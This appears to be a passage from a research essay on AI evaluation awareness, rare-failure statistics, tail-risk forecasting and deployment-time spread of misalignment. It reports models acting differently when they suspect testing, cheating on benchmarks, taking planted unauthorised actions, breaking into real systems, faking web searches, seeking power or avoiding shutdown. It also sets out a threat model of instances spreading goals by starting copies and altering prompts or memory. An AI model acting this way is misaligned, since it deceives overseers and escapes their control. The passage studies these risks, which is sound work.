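Reducing awareness and running the audit again is a more direct way to find out whether awareness improves behaviour. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions. One came from prompts in which an agent does or does not realise it is being tested, another from prompts about whether anyone is monitoring the output, and the third from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of the model's activations. A larger subtraction would have begun to damage the text.

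Subtracting any of the three made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Helping people with harmful requests increased the most. Obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased less, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

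The controls were directions built from pairs of sentences unrelated to awareness, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic calls them random vectors, but they are a stricter control than truly random directions. Their effects were weaker or not statistically significant, which is decent evidence that something along the awareness directions was holding back misbehaviour in that version.

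The results were less clear when Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos 5. The repeat used a push ten times weaker, five control directions, and 200 scenarios chosen partly because the model tended to mention testing in them. Only the direction about behaving differently when observed both reduced talk of testing and increased misbehaviour. The monitoring direction increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing talk of testing, and a direction contrasting a test with an ordinary conversation had no effect distinguishable from the controls'. Anthropic describes the controls' effects on misbehaviour as "of comparable or smaller magnitude" compared with those of the strongest awareness direction. If an irrelevant direction about trains can increase misbehaviour nearly as much, part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model.

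It is also unclear what the directions represent. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that the test-versus-conversation direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. The other directions may have similar side effects. For example, a direction that separates watched agents from unwatched ones could also represent much of a model's general caution, and a less cautious model would help with more harmful requests whether or not it believed it was being tested.

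In the transcripts that changed most in the Mythos 5 experiment, the model's reasoning often still identified a problem, such as an approval that nobody could verify, but the model then went ahead or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of testing may matter more for acting on a concern than for noticing it, although reduced caution would produce much the same pattern.

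### Newer figures

Models seem to be becoming more aware that they are being tested. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that a judge scored 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, at 6 or more out of 10 for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

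The 43% can't be compared directly with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because one counts whole transcripts and the other counts turns. The newer scoring is also stricter, since a 6 means that the verbalizer's descriptions connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. The score is still a judge's reading of those descriptions, and no intervention tested the connection. The critique's main complaint is that the card barely estimates how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

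A model that believes a situation is fake may behave better or worse. Anthropic had an investigator with a verbalizer read suspicious transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some cases, the model seemed to regard the environment as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In others, it seemed to think someone had planted an opportunity for an unauthorised action, and took it. An audit full of such cases would overstate how badly the model behaves in real use. In other cases, the model suspected a test, did not mention it and behaved well.

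Changing what the model is told gives a cleaner comparison than reading its activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line at the top, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

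This was one line in one environment, and the post calls its results very tentative. But a further check supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of the purpose-built traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. A developer who relied only on the traps would probably think the newer model was far more honest than it is.

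### How realistic a test can be

If awareness of being tested distorts audits, making them more realistic helps up to a point. Anthropic compared audits of Mythos 5 that used scenarios built from real Claude Code sessions, invented scenarios with real tools, and scenarios in which the auditor simulated everything. Awareness was lowest in the scenarios built from real sessions, and probe readings there were much like those from actual work. But the verbalizer still clearly distinguished these audits from actual work, as did the model's answers when it was asked afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test.

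The measures agreed only weakly, so a developer who checked realism with probes alone could have concluded that the problem was solved. The measures may detect different kinds of awareness, or some may just be noisy. The follow-up question may itself create suspicion, because it asks the model to consider whether it was tested.

Some audit scenarios are suspicious however well they are built, because few real users would, for example, ask a shopping assistant for enriched uranium. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rate how suspicious each scenario was, and every measure of awareness rose with the rating. A model's doubt in the audit does little harm if it would be just as doubtful of a genuine request, but if it would take the genuine request at face value, the audit measures the wrong state. Anthropic cannot yet tell which is the case, because it has no reliable supply of real transcripts with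 stakes that high.

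## Estimating how often a state will occur in deployment

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often users will produce the contexts that trigger a state. The usual evidence is a test that found no problems.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that the whole test is clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

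(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 3,000 failures in ten million queries. To rule out the earlier example's rate of five in a million, a developer would need about 600,000 trials without a failure.

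The trials also have to be drawn independently from the contexts the model will meet in deployment. If a developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each, the test produces 10,000 answers but covers only 100 contexts, so trigger contexts could make up 3% of traffic. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The bound is looser still when nobody knows what the failure will look like. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their audit would catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds more common than 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the simple 3/n bound.

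A rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic found three of the cases among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, so the rate for all four cases was about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to make this mistake. Predicting a deployment rate from either figure also requires an estimate of how often users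 will create that opportunity.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A test that finds no bad answers doesn't distinguish between a query that might produce one once in 100 runs and a query that might produce one once in a billion. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each query, which they call its elicitation probability, so they learn something even from queries that have never produced a bad answer.

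Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If one query in a thousand has a probability of 1% and the rest have one in a million, the single query contributes ten times as much risk as the other 999 combined. A larger deployment also reaches more extreme queries. Jones and colleagues therefore define Q(n) as the level that one query in n reaches:

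P(elicitation probability ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

Q(100,000) is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000 queries. A developer who has Q(n) for many values of n can also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability will exceed a given threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer when every query runs once. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i.

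A test of 1,000 queries cannot show Q(100,000) directly, so the researchers extrapolate. They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score that has no upper or lower limit and rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, finds that the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

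ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Putting in a share of 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a,  Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

(The paper mistakenly prints the first of these with −b, as its previous line shows.) The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line. They argue for the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with training. A model's loss falls predictably with more optimisation during training, and drawing more queries is also a kind of optimisation. This makes the straight line a reasonable guess, but it needs to be checked against data.

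### An illustrative forecast

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 queries. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. This gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| Queries, n | Score, ψ_n | Elicitation probability, Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
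| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the developer ran each of the 1,000 test queries once, the chance of seeing any bad answer would be about 0.02%. For 100,000 queries from the same source, it would be about 10%. The risk grows roughly 600-fold while the number of queries grows 100-fold, because the larger set typically contains queries more dangerous than any in the smaller one. The ten most dangerous queries account for more than half of the 10%.

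The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the top 1% started at one in 100,000 and everything else stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000. They did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They compared the tail fit with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

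A second set of tests involved no attacks on the model. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. These tests come closer to measuring how often a benign context puts a model into a bad state.

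| What they forecast | Average error of the tail fit | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Bad actions: most dangerous system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Bad actions: share of prompts that cause them | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by several orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the tail fit underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

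Most of the misuse figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. All the tests cover increases of at most a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far, on a log scale, as anyone has checked it.

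### Probabilities too small to sample

Sampling is a slow way to measure a small elicitation probability, and researchers had begun to look for alternatives before the forecasting paper. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random input would make a chosen token the top prediction of transformers with one to four layers. They ran 4.3 billion samples to find the true rates and picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

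One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. The other, activation extrapolation, can produce an estimate even if the event never occurs in the samples. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token.

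Both families beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the target behavior, so it can fail when such inputs are hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a follow-up, reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds nothing and the estimate is zero. The paper's method instead breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones.

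Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to models whose internals they cannot see. They send random prompts, keep the fraction that produces the most severe answers, create variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep 10% three times and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give far too long an answer.

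This method suits answer length because an answer can be somewhat too long, which gives the method intermediate steps to follow. A trigger that has no effect until the full cue is present provides no such steps. The prompts are also strings of tokens chosen by a random process, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates in deployment.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, deliberately put the model into an abnormal state by steering it towards harmful answers. They sample from the steered model and weight each answer by how likely the unsteered model was to write it, which is the same correction that Transluce's investigators use. Their method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

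A single harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will keep answering a question harmlessly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully when it wrote only its most likely reply. When sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary rephrasing can also change the risk: the worst of 25 rephrasings of one question raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. An evaluation that includes each question in only one wording can therefore miss many of the wordings most likely to produce harmful answers.

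Angell and colleagues criticise the use of fixed sentences in the earlier forecasts and offer their own estimates as a replacement. However, their test of forecasting is easier. They used 30% of 7,725 rephrasings to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, a set only about twice as large. They also split the rephrasings at random, so most questions probably appear in both sets.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most relevant of the new methods for transient states. The method samples only from the original model, but it pauses during the answers, uses internal representations to judge which beginnings are more likely to end in the rare event, and gives those beginnings more of the remaining samples. If one beginning is continued in ten copies, each copy counts for a tenth, so the total stays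 correct. In principle, a poor internal signal therefore wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate, so a probe's errors do less harm here than when the probe is used to raise alarms.

Training a model to recognise answers that are heading for failure is difficult when failures are rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, which leaves almost no examples to learn from. It may eventually be possible to calculate the probability from the weights without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does something similar for simple networks, but its method has good guarantees only before training starts.

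### Replaying real traffic before release

These methods estimate what happens on given queries, so a developer still needs queries like those the model will receive in deployment. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then measured the same kinds in real use after the model's release.

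The forecasts were fairly good for common failures. Estimates based on recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and the method usually predicted correctly whether a failure would become more or less common. For GPT-5.4, assuming that failure rates hadn't changed since the previous model worked about as well overall, but the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

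The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they corrected for those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

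Replayed traffic is also less likely than purpose-built tests to look like a test. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in both kinds of transcript, and a separate copy with a fresh context judged whether each transcript came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of purpose-built tests as tests. The rate for replayed traffic was close to that for real conversations.

The method is particularly weak for states that build up over many turns, because the replies before the cut come from the older model. If the new model would have drifted by turn 20 of its own conversation, the method can miss it. This may matter little in chat, since simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. Long agent sessions are more worrying, because the responses of files and servers also have to be simulated. Williams and colleagues had a model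 imitate the tools in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When the model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, its imitations fooled a judge 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if the judge had been guessing. Without that access, they fooled the judge 11.6% of the time.

Sample size still limits estimates for rare events. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

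### A separate cluster of triggers

A forecast from the tail assumes that the dangerous queries in deployment continue the trend among the worst queries in the test. Cues that training has built into a model can break this assumption. If the illustrative forecast also included a cue that appeared in one query in 100,000 and made the model misbehave half the time, a test of 1,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of including it. The fitted line would almost certainly be the same as before, and the forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. But there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 100,000 queries contained the cue and so had an elicitation probability of 50%.

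No fit to the ten highest scores can reveal this, because the scores of queries without the cue say nothing about the cluster.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the contexts where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. A probe could choose those contexts. In the earlier monitoring example, a probe flagged about 0.1% of ten million transcripts, and the model would misbehave in about 0.45% of new continuations from the flagged transcripts. Multiplying these two rates gives 4.5 failures per million, close to the true rate of five per million.

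That is a good estimate of the failures the probe flags, but it does little to lower the upper bound on the overall rate. If the developer also samples 9,000 unflagged transcripts and finds no failures, the upper bound for unflagged transcripts is 3/9,000, or 333 per million. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from these transcripts. To reduce it, the developer needs to sample many more of them or have a good reason to think that the probe misses few failures.

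A change in how people use the model would also make the estimate less reliable. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. But attackers adapt, and users give a more capable model harder tasks, so contexts that were too rare to matter in last year's logs can become common.

### When one instance affects another

The calculations so far also assume that sessions are independent, which is false if they share a codebase, a memory file or public text that later sessions read. A state normally ends with its context, but what a model writes in that state can become part of the next context.

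Suppose a state starts by itself in one session in a million, and each affected session passes it on to R others on average. With R = 0.5, each start leads to an expected total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 affected sessions. With R = 0.9, the total is 10. If R is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing without limit until someone intervenes. Tests that run every session separately can measure how often the state starts, but not R.

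Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that spread during deployment is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently and deliberately misaligned in the near future. The model might begin with mostly harmless aims and adopt an ambitious goal only in rare situations, such as a very large real-world task. The goal would then tend to spread, because an instance with a long-term aim benefits if other instances work towards it too. Such a model would not have to deceive its developers throughout training and testing, since the goal might never have appeared there.

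Some of the proposed channels don't require the model to plan anything. An instance might leave traces of its behaviour in shared code, and another might continue the pattern. Menon and colleagues found evidence for the second step in their trading simulation, where most of the newer models they tested drifted after inheriting another model's history. Other channels would take skill. An instance could start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, then alter system prompts and memory files, or add steering vectors on the servers that run the model.

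Redwood Research's real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood treats this as a trait that began by chance and spread through public posts. The case makes accidental spread more believable, but Redwood gives no measurements that separate the effect of those posts from the effect of a cause shared by all instances, such as a changed system prompt. A shared cause would also produce clusters of failures, but deleting the posts would not have stopped them.

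The main counterargument is that current models are poor at long, stealthy plans. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos relied on this, judging that a strategy for evading internal monitoring and security would require more care and competence than the model usually showed. Redwood largely agrees and considers this kind of spread quite unlikely for now, but expects models to improve enough soon that this limitation no longer prevents it. Redwood also doubts that a record without incidents could substitute for the limitation, because each new model is more capable than the ones that produced the record, and because misaligned instances might wait for a good opportunity.

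The argument from limited planning is weaker against accidental spread, which requires no planning. The better reply, which Redwood makes in a footnote, is that traits that spread this way would probably be unserious or lead to behaviour that people notice, as they did with Grok.

### How risk reports treat rare states

According to Redwood, the Mythos report was the only one from a major developer to discuss spread during a particular deployment. The corresponding documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Redwood calls Anthropic's analysis largely good but found that the report's overall assessment never referred to that analysis. Redwood wants the assessment to examine whether a model's motives stay stable during deployment instead of assuming that they do.

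Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that is present everywhere from misalignment that depends on context. It claims that unknown, severe misalignment of the first kind is "very unlikely". For the second kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This difference is sensible because a test that finds no misalignment is much better evidence against the kind that shows everywhere than against the kind that needs a cue. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters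 off*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

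The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Much like the reply to Redwood, their agreement therefore depends on what the models cannot yet do, and it provides little evidence about how rarely the models enter a dangerous state.
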